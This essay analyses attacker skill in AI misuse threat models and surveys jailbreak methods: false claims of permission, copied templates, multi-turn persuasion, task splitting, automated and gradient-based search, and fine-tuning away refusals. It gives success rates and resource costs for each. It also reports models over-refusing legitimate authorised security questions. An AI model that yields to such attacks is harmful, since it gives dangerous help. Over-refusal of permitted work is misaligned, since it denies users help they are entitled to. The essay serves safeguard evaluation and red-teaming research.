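# Attacker skill in threat models of AI misuse

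## What a misuse threat model contains and where skill enters

Large AI models can explain, plan and write code in almost every technical field, and a small part of what they can do would help someone break into a computer network or make a dangerous pathogen. Developers train their models to refuse such requests and build filters around them. Some people get past these defences with a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model to give help the defences should have blocked. Whether harm follows depends a good deal on what the person could already do and how hard it was for them to get the model's help.

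A misuse threat model is an attempt to write down, before any harm happens, how people might use an AI model to cause it. The practice comes from cybersecurity and national security. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Its *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) describes threat modeling as a systematic way of anticipating how different people might misuse a model and mapping the routes from the model to the outcome.

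Suppose a man with no programming background wants to extort money from a hospital. In a threat model of this case, he is the actor and extortion is his goal. The AI model is whatever system he can access, and its safeguards are everything the developer uses to stop him. To turn the model's help into harm, he has to complete a chain of steps: get into the hospital's network, spread through it, lock the files and collect the money without the police tracing him. The baseline is the tools and information he would have without this model.

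The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) advises developers to spell out the chain, state what skills, tools and resources an attack requires, and look for the bottlenecks that stop most attackers. For example, if people like this man never get into the network, a model that writes excellent ransom notes changes little.

Uplift is how much better an attacker does with the model than with the baseline alone. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares each actor's existing expertise, money, equipment and contacts to a partly built ladder, to which the model adds some of the missing rungs. The same model can therefore bring one actor within reach of a harmful outcome and leave another far from it.

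People often forget to compare against a baseline. *The PPOu Framework* (Goldstein and Sastry, 2024) describes a 2023 exercise in which MIT students got chatbots to suggest four potential pandemic pathogens. Policymakers took notice, but the exercise did not compare the chatbots with a search engine, and later studies that did measure uplift found less clear-cut results.

The baseline also changes over time. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, illustrates this with Log4Shell, a software flaw from December 2021. A jailbreak would have been serious if it had led a model to find Log4Shell before any other tool could. The same jailbreak today gives an attacker nothing, because every scanner detects the flaw. Developers disagree about how to handle this. Measuring each model against whatever is currently available keeps the comparison realistic, but the Frontier Model Forum warns of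 "risk creep", in which many models each add a little risk and none crosses a threshold. The alternative is to keep the baseline fixed. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks* (2025) does roughly that. It first uses threat intelligence, past cases and expert review to estimate the risk when attackers use little or no AI, then adds the uplift from AI.

### The layers a jailbreak has to get through

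Safeguards come in layers, and a jailbreak that gets past one may fail against the next. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) describes an imaginary developer with a fairly full set. The developer trains its model to refuse harmful requests. A separate AI system, called a safety classifier, checks each request and blocks dangerous ones, and a second classifier checks the answer alongside the request. The developer suspends users who repeatedly make suspicious requests, then bans them, and in bad cases reports them to the authorities. Identity checks make it hard for banned users to return under another name. The developer also pays for reports of new jailbreaks and retrains the model and classifiers against known ones every 24 hours.

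Anthropic lists classifiers, access controls, safety training and offline monitoring as safeguards for its Claude Fable 5 model. It set the classifiers to block even some harmless questions about security, so a request has to look clearly safe to pass them.

Broad classes of jailbreak run into these layers in different places.

| Class of jailbreak | Layer it has to defeat first | Layer that may still stop it |
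|---|---|---|
| Reframing: the user gives the request an innocent purpose or a fictional setting | Refusal training | Both classifiers, if the dangerous content is still recognisable |
| Disguise: the user hides the wording of the request | Refusal training and the classifier that reads requests | The classifier that reads answers |
| Splitting: the user spreads the request over many harmless-looking questions | Both classifiers, where they read one exchange at a time | Monitoring of the whole account over time |
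| Automated search: a program tries large numbers of variants | Refusal training and both classifiers | Account bans, because failed attempts pile up in the logs |

A jailbreak does not remove barriers outside the model, such as the physical controls and supply-chain security that the Frontier Model Forum, in a brief on AI and biology, counts among what it calls societal safeguards. An attacker doesn't need a jailbreak for an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, run and alter. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, points out that a malicious user can switch off the external filters on such a model and retrain it until it stops refusing. That user does need to know how to run and retrain a model.

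### Two people with opposite skills

Attacker skill includes at least two largely unrelated abilities, and a person can be strong in one and weak in the other. Domain skill is knowledge of the harmful task itself, such as laboratory biology or software exploitation. Prompting skill is knowledge of how to get past a model's safeguards. Anthropic separates the two in its draft scale for rating jailbreaks and notes that a finding can be high on one and low on the other.

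An attacker may be a trained biologist who has never tried a jailbreak. Zhang describes a similar case, a radicalised researcher with graduate training in microbiology who works alone over several months. She has access to a shared university laboratory, less than $1,000 to spend and hardly any experience of AI beyond ordinary chatbots. She already has much of the knowledge a model could offer, so Zhang suggests testing whether the model helps her as a planner or collaborator. She is less prepared to get past the model's safeguards, and may well give up after the first refusal unless she is stubborn or somebody gives her a jailbreak technique.

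The second person is a practised jailbreaker who cannot do laboratory work. He can get answers, but he then has to judge and use them. Anthropic scores a jailbreak's capability gain lower if it produces a mixture of good and bad output, because the attacker still has to supply the expert judgment that the output was supposed to replace. The jailbreaker lacks that judgment, and he also lacks hands-on technique, which people mostly learn through practice and from mentors.

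Both of them would probably count as "moderately capable" in a threat model with a single rating for skill, and that rating would be wrong for both. Safeguards are the main obstacle for her and almost irrelevant for him. Better explanations from the AI model would help him more than her.

Even careful schemes capture prompting skill poorly. Zhang describes attackers by six attributes, and the one closest to prompting skill, "technical sophistication", has five tiers. The lowest covers writing prompts, the second covers running one's own copy of a model, and the higher tiers cover altering its parameters and more advanced work. Someone extremely good at jailbreaking through a chat window would be in the lowest tier, along with someone who has never tried it. Zhang also puts the microbiologist in the second tier, although the description fits the first, and other users of the scale will probably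 make similar mistakes.

Resources make up the rest of what an attacker brings. Money pays for equipment and for AI use. The two are worth treating separately because, in UK AI Security Institute work that Zhang cites, larger budgets for running a model were associated with more success on cyber tasks. Computing power helps an attacker automate the search for a jailbreak or retrain an open-weight model. Time lets an attacker fail and try again. In a dataset of American terrorism cases that Zhang uses, about a fifth of planning cycles lasted ten days or less, and nearly all finished within three years.

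Threat models handle willingness to risk detection worse than any other resource. Zhang's six attributes do not list it separately, although bans, identity checks and reports to the police all work by making attempts risky. Clymer and colleagues measure the effect of a ban in hours, by having a separate team of testers find out how long it takes to regain access. This accounts for the inconvenience of losing an account, but not for people who stop after the first warning because they are frightened.

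### Finding a jailbreak and using one

If the jailbreaker published what he knew, the biologist could get past the safeguards without learning any prompting skill. The difficulty of a jailbreak therefore has to be measured with two numbers. Discovery difficulty is the skill, time, money and attempts needed to find a working technique. Use difficulty is what it takes to apply a technique that someone else found.

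Finding a jailbreak can take far longer than using it. Suppose 1,000 people want the same forbidden help from a model, and only one of them has the skill to find a jailbreak, which takes her 100 hours. While she keeps it to herself, she is the only one who can get the help. Once she posts it, each of the other 999 needs only a minute to paste it in. The average is then about seven minutes per person, even though one person spent 100 hours and everyone else spent one minute. If a developer truthfully announces that the jailbreak "took an expert 100 hours", readers still can't tell whether one person or a thousand can now use it.

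A technique can also be easy to find but hard to use. For example, it may be described in a freely available paper but require every user to write code and rent computing power, so most newcomers could not use it.

Clymer and colleagues define a universal jailbreak as one that works across a whole domain of harmful requests and that software, or a person making a trivial effort, can apply to any question. They also observe that the people who find and share such jailbreaks may have no wish to do harm. Their imaginary developer therefore lets its testers search the internet for jailbreaks and buy them on the dark web, with as much money as a novice attacker would have. This seems right, because testers who have to invent everything themselves measure how hard jailbreaks are to discover, and the biologist may never have to discover one.

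Either amount also has to be compared with what the attacker hopes to save or how long the project will take. A hundred hours, or two and a half working weeks, would put off somebody who hoped to save an afternoon, but it is a small addition to a project that will take a year.

### Who the attackers might be

Threat models usually sort possible attackers into skill tiers, with novices at the bottom, trained individuals above them, and expert teams and states at the top, but the boundaries between tiers vary. Clymer and colleagues define a novice as someone with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000. *Threat Models*, by the AI security company Irregular, begins with non-technical people and moves up through technical non-experts to niche experts such as cybercrime groups. Zhang summarises a scheme from the research organisation RAND that has five levels for attackers who want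 to steal a model. The second level is one person proficient in information security with a few weeks and up to $10,000. Companies' own safety policies use "novice" and "expert" more loosely.

According to the Frontier Model Forum, company frameworks for cyber risk focus mainly on whether a model lets low-skilled people do what previously required skill. They generally set no thresholds for the most capable groups, who might do the greatest harm. The Forum leaves open how to weigh a small gain for many novices against a gain that lets one capable actor carry out a large attack.

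*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) estimates how many people are in each tier for biology, counting only those who could afford the equipment. The last column is the share who would try to make a virus as a weapon in a given year, without further help from AI.

| Tier | People worldwide | Plausible range | Would try in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctorate in laboratory biology | 150,000 | 40,000 to 400,000 | 0.3 per million |
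| Bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics | 20 million | 10 to 40 million | 0.03 per million |
| Everyone else with the means | 200 million | 100 to 400 million | 0.01 per million |

The bottom tier is more than a thousand times the size of the top one, so the risk depends heavily on whether AI can help people without training. Righetti rates the quality of the evidence on head counts as high, since countries publish statistics on degrees, but rates the evidence on intent as low, since experts disagree and security agencies may be holding private data. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* adds that people with the motive rarely have the expertise and resources. Multiplying the size of a tier by an average rate of intent can easily hide this pattern.

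Persistence is almost as hard to estimate. Righetti assumes that about half of would-be attackers give up with each doubling of the time required. Of those willing to spend one month, about 16% would last six months (plausible range 7% to 40%) and about 4% would last two years. The curve draws on terrorist case studies and a survey of experts and forecasters, with data on diets, New Year's resolutions and gym memberships as a sanity check. The need for such varied sources suggests how little direct data there is on attackers' persistence. If the curve is roughly right, a delay of a few months removes most attackers, and a published jailbreak that saves those months would bring many of them back.

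Goldstein and Sastry argue that malicious use is hard to estimate mainly because analysts know too little about models and attackers. Developers do not build a model's abilities by hand, so they cannot be sure what it can do or how much skill it takes to draw an ability out. Attackers' skills, resources and intentions are also hard to find out. Without this information, analysts tend to imagine adversaries who think as they do. In the 1980s, American officials feared that public encryption code would help the Soviets break into US networks, but the threat that emerged was criminals using encryption to hide from the police. Goldstein and Sastry propose asking first whether a model could be used for a given misuse, then how well it would work, and then whether anyone is using it that way.

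Some recent evidence on the last question casts a little doubt on the tiers. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, examined 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They gave each account a risk score that combined the actor's threat profile, the model's contribution and the likely impact. Technical skill correlated only weakly (0.28) with the rest of the score. The riskiest actors differed more clearly in their requests, which were more often for hands-on work inside a network they had already entered. Claude graded the actors' skill from their prompts and use of tools. The sample contains only people whom Anthropic caught and could describe in detail, so it would miss anyone skilled enough at prompting to stay unnoticed.

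## What each kind of jailbreak demands of its user

The simplest way to try to get forbidden help from a model is to lie to it, which takes one sentence. One of the most technical is to download an open-weight model and retrain it until it stops refusing. Methods in between include copied templates, long conversations, combinations of known tricks, splitting a task into harmless-looking parts, and programs that search for a jailbreak automatically. All these methods differ in how much prompting skill, domain skill, access, computing power and patience they need, and in whether the same trick works on the next request.

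Researchers usually compare jailbreaks by attack success rate, the share of harmful requests on which a jailbreak gets a useful answer. Rates from different studies are hard to compare. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, could not reproduce some published rates, partly because researchers define success differently. Some count any answer that isn't a refusal, while others count only answers that serve the harmful purpose. A success rate also leaves out how much work each attempt took, which matters most for a threat model.

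### False claims and copied templates

A user makes a false claim of permission by telling the model they have a legitimate role, such as a student doing a lab exercise or a professional testing a client's network, before making a request. The model cannot verify the role. The user needs only a chat window and enough domain skill to sound plausible, and can repeat the claim with every request.

*CyberDualEval* (Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues, 2026) measured how such a claim changes the responses of five current models. It used 50 tasks built on software flaws and put one of four invented contexts before the request. Three of the models hardly changed. Claude Opus 5.5 still refused every risky request, but it also answered fewer safe ones, going from 53.4% without a claim to between 37.0% and 50.7% with one. The claims did help the attacker with GPT-5.6 Terra, which refused 54.5% of risky requests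 without a claim and between 20.8% and 50.6% with one.

Claiming permission can make a model more likely to refuse, even when the claim is true. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,390 requests from students defending computer networks in an American competition. Models from 2024 refused 21.8% of the requests that mentioned authorisation and 11.6% of the others. Removing the mention from the first group of requests lowered their refusal rate to 13.7%. The paper suggests that models may have learned to treat talk of permission as a sign of a jailbreak.

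*How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026) describes 400 runs with four smaller or older models, in which each run was presented to the model as an authorised security test. No model kept refusing after the software repeated the claim of authorisation once. The wording of the lie therefore seems to matter less than the choice of model, and an attacker who knows which model to lie to may need hardly any other prompting skill.

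Using a copied template requires even less of the user, who finds a ready-made text and pastes the request into it. The text is usually a role for the model to play, a fixed format for the answer or a way of encoding the request. This takes no domain skill or understanding of why the template works. But developers can copy a public template as easily as attackers can, and train their models against it.

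Old templates now almost never work against the best-defended models. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), Nicola Franco of the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence tested Anthropic's models on 7,826 harmful requests. An attempt counted as a success only if at least four of five AI judges, each from a different company, rated the answer harmful. Six fixed templates and encodings succeeded in 80 of 46,956 attempts on Opus 4.8 (about one in 590) and 17 of 46,956 on Fable 5 (about one in 2,760).

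Open-weight models resist templates less well. Maple and colleagues tried eleven known attacks on eight such models, with one message per attempt. Role-play and templates worked best, producing unsafe answers 35.7% of the time, followed by attacks that wrap the request in a structured format, at 32.8%. Encodings, direct orders to ignore the rules and small changes of wording produced them 12.0% to 14.9% of the time, little more than the 11.1% for plain requests. These figures are rough, because the automated judge wrongly flagged 37.9% of safe answers and missed 16.4% of unsafe ones. Results also varied widely between models. Three smaller models became about 21 percentage points less safe under attack, while three of the five larger ones gave fewer unsafe answers to the jailbreaks than to the plain requests, possibly because they recognise the template itself and refuse whatever is in it.

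### Conversations that the user adapts

Someone who adapts a jailbreak by hand reads each refusal and changes the next message accordingly. Often they start with innocent questions and move towards the forbidden one over many turns. The only tool they need is a chat window, but they have to recognize what triggered the refusal and find a more acceptable way to continue. Domain skill also helps, because the questions have to fit a believable project.

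*Artificial Intelligence and Extremist Capability* (Klempner, 2026), written for the Global Network on Extremism and Technology, describes a test of this kind. In February 2026, researchers at Alice, an AI safety company, posed as a lone individual and asked several leading models for help with biological weapons and explosives, using only conversation and persuasion. Experts with doctorate-level knowledge of chemistry and biology checked the answers, and a model failed if it gave information that was both highly unsafe and specific enough to act on. In one 54-page session, a model helped with every stage from obtaining dangerous biological material to using it.

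Klempner, who works for Alice, gives no success rate and no count of failed conversations, so the test shows that conversation can be enough but not how often. He is right that the approach required no technical sophistication, but that doesn't mean anybody could do it. The testers were professionals who knew how to hide their intent at the start and keep each question in proportion to the last answer. Giving untrained people the same task would have been a better test of how much skill it takes.

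*Guarding the Guardrails* (2025) describes a human red-teaming challenge in which players used impersonation and fiction in 696 dialogues, 51% of the total. Success rates ranged from 9.4% for encodings to 17.2% for the most successful family of techniques. If each dialogue were an independent try, a player would need roughly six to eleven dialogues per success. That seems well within reach for a patient amateur if the service lets them keep trying. Klempner notes that some developers can shut down a chat once it reaches a dangerous topic, while others let the user adjust and continue after a refusal.

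Developers can make long conversations more expensive. Miah, Anika and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, trained a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, to review the whole conversation for signs of manipulation before each answer. They then ran seven multi-turn attacks, with AI models playing the attacker, and the average success rate fell from 74.9% to 14.5%. They also calculated the effort behind each success:

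effort per success = average effort per harmful request ÷ attack success rate

Effort here means turns, attempts or rounds of search, depending on the attack. The defence multiplied it by 3.1 for the least affected attack and by 122 for the most affected. In the latter case, the success rate fell from 86.7% to 1.7%, which accounts for a factor of 51, and longer attempts account for the remaining factor of about 2.4. The model tested was small and had no outside filters, which made it an easy target, so the multipliers are weak evidence about commercial systems. They show that the same defence can slow one attack only a little and nearly stop another, so any single figure for "effort to jailbreak" is suspect.

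### Combining known techniques

Experienced attackers combine techniques to get through several layers of safeguards, for example using one against the model's refusal training and another against the safety classifiers around it. To do this, they need to know well what others have tried, have a sense of which layer is blocking them, and take enough care that the final answer is still usable.

Skill at persuading a model is often the wrong skill for a jailbreak, because the provider's filters may keep the user from reaching a model they could persuade. In the full *CyberDualEval* test, Saebo and colleagues found that these filters, including automatic switches to another model, produced 99.5% of the refusals recorded for closed models. The model itself explicitly refused in only 28 of 5,614 cases.

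Competitions suggest something similar. HackerOne and Hack The Box, two companies that run security testing and training, held a ten-day contest in which 217 active players attempted 11 challenges. *Inside the AI Red Teaming CTF* (b3rt0ll0 z4nn, 2025), the organisers' summary, reports that simple jailbreaks did well in some places but layered defences still succeeded in others.

Finding a combination of jailbreak techniques that works takes many attempts, which the developer can see. Whoever finds one can then write it down as a template for others to paste in, at least until the developer blocks it.

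### Splitting the task

An attacker can split a harmful request into questions that each look harmless, then combine the answers. Doing this by hand takes little persuasion but a good deal of domain skill, because the attacker has to know what the parts are and how they fit together.

*Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) tested whether software could supply that knowledge. A weak open model, Qwen2.5-7B, did both the splitting and the reassembly. On its own, it did little better than guessing on the original questions. The strong target model answered only the harmless-looking parts. For comparison, the paper tested four ordinary jailbreaks, and every method could call the target up to twelve times per question. The results below are percentages of 50 biology questions answered correctly. The last column shows results after the weak model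 was trained to split questions better.

| Target model | Asked directly | Best ordinary jailbreak | Splitting | Splitting after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.3 | 18.7 | 45.3 | 50.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0 | 46.7 | 41.6 | 46.0 |
| o3 | 31.3 | 56.7 | 52.0 | 68.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.7 | 88.7 | 79.3 | 82.0 |

Splitting a task into smaller questions made the largest difference with GPT-5, which refused nearly all direct requests but answered 48.3% of the smaller questions. Ordinary jailbreaks worked better than splitting with Gemini 2.5 Pro, which refused much less. So an attacker has most reason to split a task when the model is well defended.

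The benchmark probably overstates how well the method works. Brown and colleagues started from 4,800 candidate questions and kept those that safety-trained models refused, weak models got wrong and strong models could answer. A weak helper and a strong target do well together under exactly these conditions. The questions were also multiple-choice, whereas a real project involves a long series of interdependent steps, and someone has to notice when an answer is wrong. Software may lower the domain skill needed to ask the questions but do little to lower the skill needed to use the answers.

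An attacker who wants to avoid account monitoring needs several accounts, which is a matter of money and nerve more than skill.

### Automated search

In an automated search, one AI model attacks another. The attacking model writes a prompt, revises it based on the target's answer and tries again, while a scoring model selects the most promising versions. The user doesn't have to be good at conversation, but does need access through an API (which lets software send requests to a model), an attacking model that won't refuse to take part, and a computer that can run it or the money to rent one.

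Franco ran such searches with an open-source toolkit and uncensored open-weight models of 27 and 32 billion parameters, hosted on local graphics processors. No human expert took part. The strongest search succeeded on 8.5% of harmful requests against Opus 4.8, 5.0% against Fable 5 and 8.8% against Fable 5.1. Over half of the successes against each Fable model came at the first step of the search, so an attacker with one request in mind would need few attempts to find out whether it was among the easy ones.

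Money and monitoring still limit attackers. Franco gave up one campaign against Fable 5.1 because of the cost, and the tests left out the output filters and account monitoring that protect a commercial service. The *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) from FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, gives the cost as the expected dollars needed to find a universal jailbreak.

Better safety training also raises the number of tries an attack needs. When Miah and colleagues tested their defence against an automated attack that sends a single message at a time, the average number of attempts rose from about 3.5 to between 8 and 9. A program can easily make the extra attempts, but even after ten, the attack had succeeded on only 38.3% of requests for one defended model and 16.7% for another, compared with more than 90% for both before the defence.

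### Gradient-based optimisation

Gradient-based methods use mathematics instead of an attacking model. A program can use the target model's parameters to calculate how small changes to a prompt would make a forbidden answer more or less likely, then improve the prompt step by step. The resulting prompt may look like nonsense to a human. The attacker needs machine-learning skill and graphics processors, but no domain skill or talent for persuasion.

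The main obstacle to optimising a jailbreak is access to the model's parameters. Developers of closed models keep these secret, so the attacker has to optimise on an open model and hope that the result transfers. Nearly all the attempts then happen on the attacker's own machine, where no developer can log them or ban anyone. In 2023 Zou and colleagues showed that this could work, and that one optimised text could transfer to models it was not made for. For a while it seemed that a single expert might produce a string of characters that anyone could paste into any chatbot to jailbreak it.

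Attacks now transfer less dependably between models. Maple and colleagues report that attacks tuned to one model or family do not always work on a wider range of systems, and that newer models may resist methods from several years ago. Still, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that malicious actors may be able to use open-weight models to find weaknesses in similar closed ones. A developer that releases an open model closely related to its closed product could therefore make such attacks easier.

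### Altering an open-weight model

An attacker with an open-weight model can remove its refusals by training it a little further on examples of compliance. After that, the model complies with every request, and there is no account for a provider to ban.

Undoing an open model's safety training was already cheap in 2023. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites one team that did it to Llama 2-Chat 70B, then a large open model, for less than $200 of computing, and another that needed only about a hundred training examples. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) used close to 1,500 examples to undo the safety training of 22 models for their experiments. The examples and the computing are minor expenses, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* expects many users to lack either the skill or the incentive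 to do this.

One proposed remedy is to leave dangerous material out of the training data, so that there is less to unlock. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) casts doubt on whether this makes tampering harder. In its experiments, an unfiltered model was given the apparent resistance of a filtered one, with few resources, by changing only the mathematical form of the unfiltered model's parameters. If that holds more widely, filtering may add little or nothing to the work of tampering, although a filtered model could still contain less of that material at the start.

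Attackers may not have to alter anything. The three open-weight models that Saebo and colleagues tested refused five, ten and none of 1,290 cybersecurity requests. They completed about 60% of the risky tasks whose success the researchers could check. The researchers used all three through a hosting service, so a user wouldn't need powerful hardware. For this kind of request, a threat model should probably assume that getting past safeguards takes almost no skill, and focus instead on how capable the best open model is.

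Klempner argues that safeguards on closed models are still worth having, because open models lag behind on the hardest tasks and because learning to use and unlock an open model takes enough extra work that some attackers give up. His first reason looks stronger than his second if current open models refuse as rarely in other fields as they do in cybersecurity.

### The demands compared

The table gives rough ratings for someone who has to do the work personally. "Prompting skill" includes any programming needed to get past the safeguards. "Domain skill" covers only the skill needed to get an answer, not the skill needed to use that answer in the real world.

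| Kind of jailbreak | Prompting skill | Domain skill | Access | Computing power | Attempts | Reusability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False claim of permission | Very low | Low | Chat | None | One or a few | Same claim fits many requests |
| Copied template | Very low | None | Chat | None | One or a few | High until the developer blocks it |
| Adapted conversation | Moderate to high | Moderate | Chat | None | Several conversations, some very long | Approach carries over, wording often doesn't |
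| Combination of techniques | High | Low to moderate | Chat or API | Little or none | Many | High once someone has written it down |
| Splitting the task | Low by hand, moderate with software | High by hand, lower with software | Chat or API, plus a weak open model if automated | Little | About a dozen calls per question in tests | Method carries over, but each task needs a new split |
| Automated search | Moderate, low with a ready-made toolkit | Enough to recognise a good answer | API, plus an uncensored model | Graphics processors or rented time | From a few to dozens per request | Toolkit carries over, single prompts may not |
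| Gradient-based optimisation | High | None | Parameters of an open model, then chat or API | Graphics processors | Many, mostly on the attacker's machine | High if the result transfers |
| Altering an open-weight model | High, or none if the model rarely refuses | None | Model parameters | Under $200 for one large model in 2023 | One round of training | Complete for that model |

Using a jailbreak technique can take less skill than building it, so the table should not be read as a scale of attackers from amateur to expert. Threat models often miss this difference when they rate attackers by technical sophistication. For tree search, the most elaborate method Franco tested, someone had to invent the method, program it and prepare an uncensored model to run it. A person who downloads the finished toolkit does none of that work. Similarly, a person who uses an open-weight model that someone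 else has already altered doesn't have to alter it themselves.

A conversation that the attacker adapts as it goes ranks lowest on a technical scale such as Zhang's, but it takes judgment that nobody can package, such as knowing what to say after the fourth refusal. A written transcript helps only while the model keeps reacting in the same way. An attacker with no technical background may therefore get further with a toolkit than through conversation, even though the toolkit's method is far more sophisticated.

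More sophisticated jailbreaks aren't reliably more successful. Encoding a request looks more technical than asking persuasively, but it worked much less well on the Anthropic models. How much a complicated method helps also depends on the target model. Against Fable 5, Franco got 0.4% of harmful requests through with a single persuasive message and 5.0% with tree search. Against its successor, Fable 5.1, the rates were 7.6% and 8.8%, so an attacker would have had little reason to use tree search.

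A threat model should rate how hard a jailbreak is to discover and how hard it is to use, instead of rating its sophistication. If there is room for only one rating, difficulty of use is usually more relevant because it applies to far more people.

### When another model does the attacking

Human prompting skill might stop mattering if software can take over the prompting. The most systematic evidence comes from Panfilov and colleagues, who ran AI attackers against AI targets in more than 600 pairings, using four methods that imitate human persuasion and rewriting. The attacker had up to 25 tries at each of 50 harmful requests and needed only one success per request. They measured each model's general capability by its score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects.

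An attacker model's average success rose roughly linearly with its exam score. Against any one target, success depended on the gap between the attacker's score and the target's, following an S-shaped curve called a sigmoid. Success was low when the attacker was much weaker than the target, rose steeply as the attacker's score approached the target's, and leveled off when the attacker was far stronger.

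To describe the curve, the researchers convert each score or success rate *p*, written as a fraction, with the logit function, which stretches out differences near 0 and 1:

logit(*p*) = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*))

gap = logit(attacker's score) − logit(target's score)

logit(success rate) = 1.73 × gap − 0.79

1.73 and −0.79 are medians across the targets, excluding a few that fitted badly. The researchers treat a human attacker as a model that scores 89.8% and never improves. The formula gives the following predictions for some example targets.

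| Target's exam score | Gap | Predicted success of the human attacker |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | +0.79 | 64% |
| 89.8% | 0 | 31% |
| 95% | −0.77 | 11% |
| 99% | −2.42 | 0.7% |

Under this forecast, people will become steadily less able to jailbreak models as the models become more capable than they are. The direction is plausible, since a more capable model should be better at recognizing what a user is trying to do, but the numbers are much less trustworthy.

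An exam score is an odd measure of a person's skill at jailbreaking. In Panfilov and colleagues' data, attackers' success correlated most strongly with scores on the social-science parts of the exam, including psychology, and less strongly with scores in science and mathematics. They suggest that good attackers may draw on psychological insight and persuasiveness, which a multiple-choice test doesn't measure directly. A person could score badly on the exam and still be an excellent manipulator. The forecast is also very sensitive to small changes in score near the top of the scale, where four more correct answers per hundred account for the difference between 11% and 0.7% in the table.

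Unlike the four automated methods, people can learn a trick on one request and carry it over to the next. The researchers also acknowledge that human testers have found strategies that automated systems did not find on their own. A forecast based on 25 fresh tries per request doesn't account for someone who works on one technique for a month and then uses it everywhere.

Capability alone doesn't determine how robust a model is. Four early Llama models resisted attack far better than their exam scores would predict, probably because of heavy safety training, but later Llama models did not. Fable 5.1 was easier to persuade than the older Fable 5. Franco had switched to a newer attacking model in the meantime, so the size of that difference is uncertain, and one reversal can't refute a trend across 29 targets. Still, developers' choices can outweigh the trend for a given model, and attackers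 can pick the least robust model that is good enough for their purpose.

An AI attacker mostly replaces human prompting skill with the need for a strong model that won't refuse to help. Such a model is easier to get than talent because anyone can download and copy it. The person using it still needs some domain skill. Panfilov and colleagues counted a request as a success if any of the 25 answers was harmful, and an independent judge checked all of them. They found that a better judge inside the attack did not produce better prompts and only helped pick the best one. A real attacker has to do that picking, and a novice may not be able to tell a correct answer from a confident wrong one.

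If an attacker's open model were as capable as the closed one, they could ask that model directly and skip the jailbreak. They need the closed model only for tasks the open one can't do. In that case the attacking model is usually weaker than its target, and the sigmoid predicts poor results for such pairings. In the most unequal pairings, the success rate never went above 20%.

Splitting a task avoids some of this difficulty, because the weaker model can send the stronger one ordinary questions instead of having to trick it. In tests by Brown and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B got 13.3% of the answers right when it attacked GPT-5 by repeatedly rewriting its prompts, and 45.3% when it split the questions. A forecast based only on the rewriting attack would have missed most of that risk.

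A threat model that includes automated attacks should therefore list the best open model its attackers could realistically run, alongside their education and budget. That entry will go out of date quickly. Panfilov and colleagues recommend retesting deployed systems whenever a much stronger open model comes out, since an attacker can become more dangerous by downloading it, without learning anything new.

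## Measuring safeguards in hours of expert work

The most direct way to measure how hard a jailbreak is to discover is to time skilled people as they look for one. A developer or outside tester gives a red team a fixed list of harmful requests, access to the model with its safeguards on, and a rule for what counts as success. Timing ends when one technique gets useful answers across the list.

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a large test of this kind. Anthropic put safety classifiers around Claude 3.5 Sonnet to block dangerous chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear knowledge, then challenged independent jailbreakers to get answers to ten forbidden questions. To succeed, they had to find a single technique that drew detailed answers to all ten. Over two months, 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours trying, for a reward of up to $15,000, and none succeeded.

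### Choices that change the result

The definition of success can greatly change the result of such a test. In February 2025, Anthropic opened a guarded model to the public for a week, with eight questions about chemical weapons. Participants spent about 3,700 hours on it. Four of them got answers to all eight questions, but Anthropic accepted only one of their techniques as universal. It called another borderline because the user had to supply parts of one answer and rework the prompt for some of the other questions. The test therefore gives about one success per 3,700 hours if the technique must be universal, or one per 925 hours if answering all eight questions is enough. FAR.AI's *AI Security Leaderboard* uses a looser rule and counts a jailbreak as universal if it succeeds on more than 75% of requests in at least one area of misuse.

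The rule also has to cover the quality of the answers, because some jailbreaks make the model less capable. In Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a model's score on doctorate-level science questions fell from 74% to as low as 32% under some of the techniques. If timing stops at the first answer that isn't a refusal, the test can count a jailbreak as a success even when it has made the model much less useful to the attacker.

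Testers often know more than an attacker would. In Anthropic's public demo, an automated grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough. A real attacker could only find out by following the instructions, which is slower and harder. Professional red teams may get far more information. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report published with that model, outside testers could read the reasoning of the AI system that monitors conversations and see in real time how the classifiers labelled each attempt. Many had also tested earlier OpenAI models and brought their techniques with them, but the count of hours starts from zero with each new model.

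Account bans would also slow the search. In tests of its newer classifiers, Anthropic counted 198,000 attempts in 1,700 hours, or nearly two a minute, which would be easy to notice on an ordinary account. Anthropic also left its classifiers unchanged throughout the public demo. In normal use, it could have investigated repeat offenders and patched weaknesses as they appeared.

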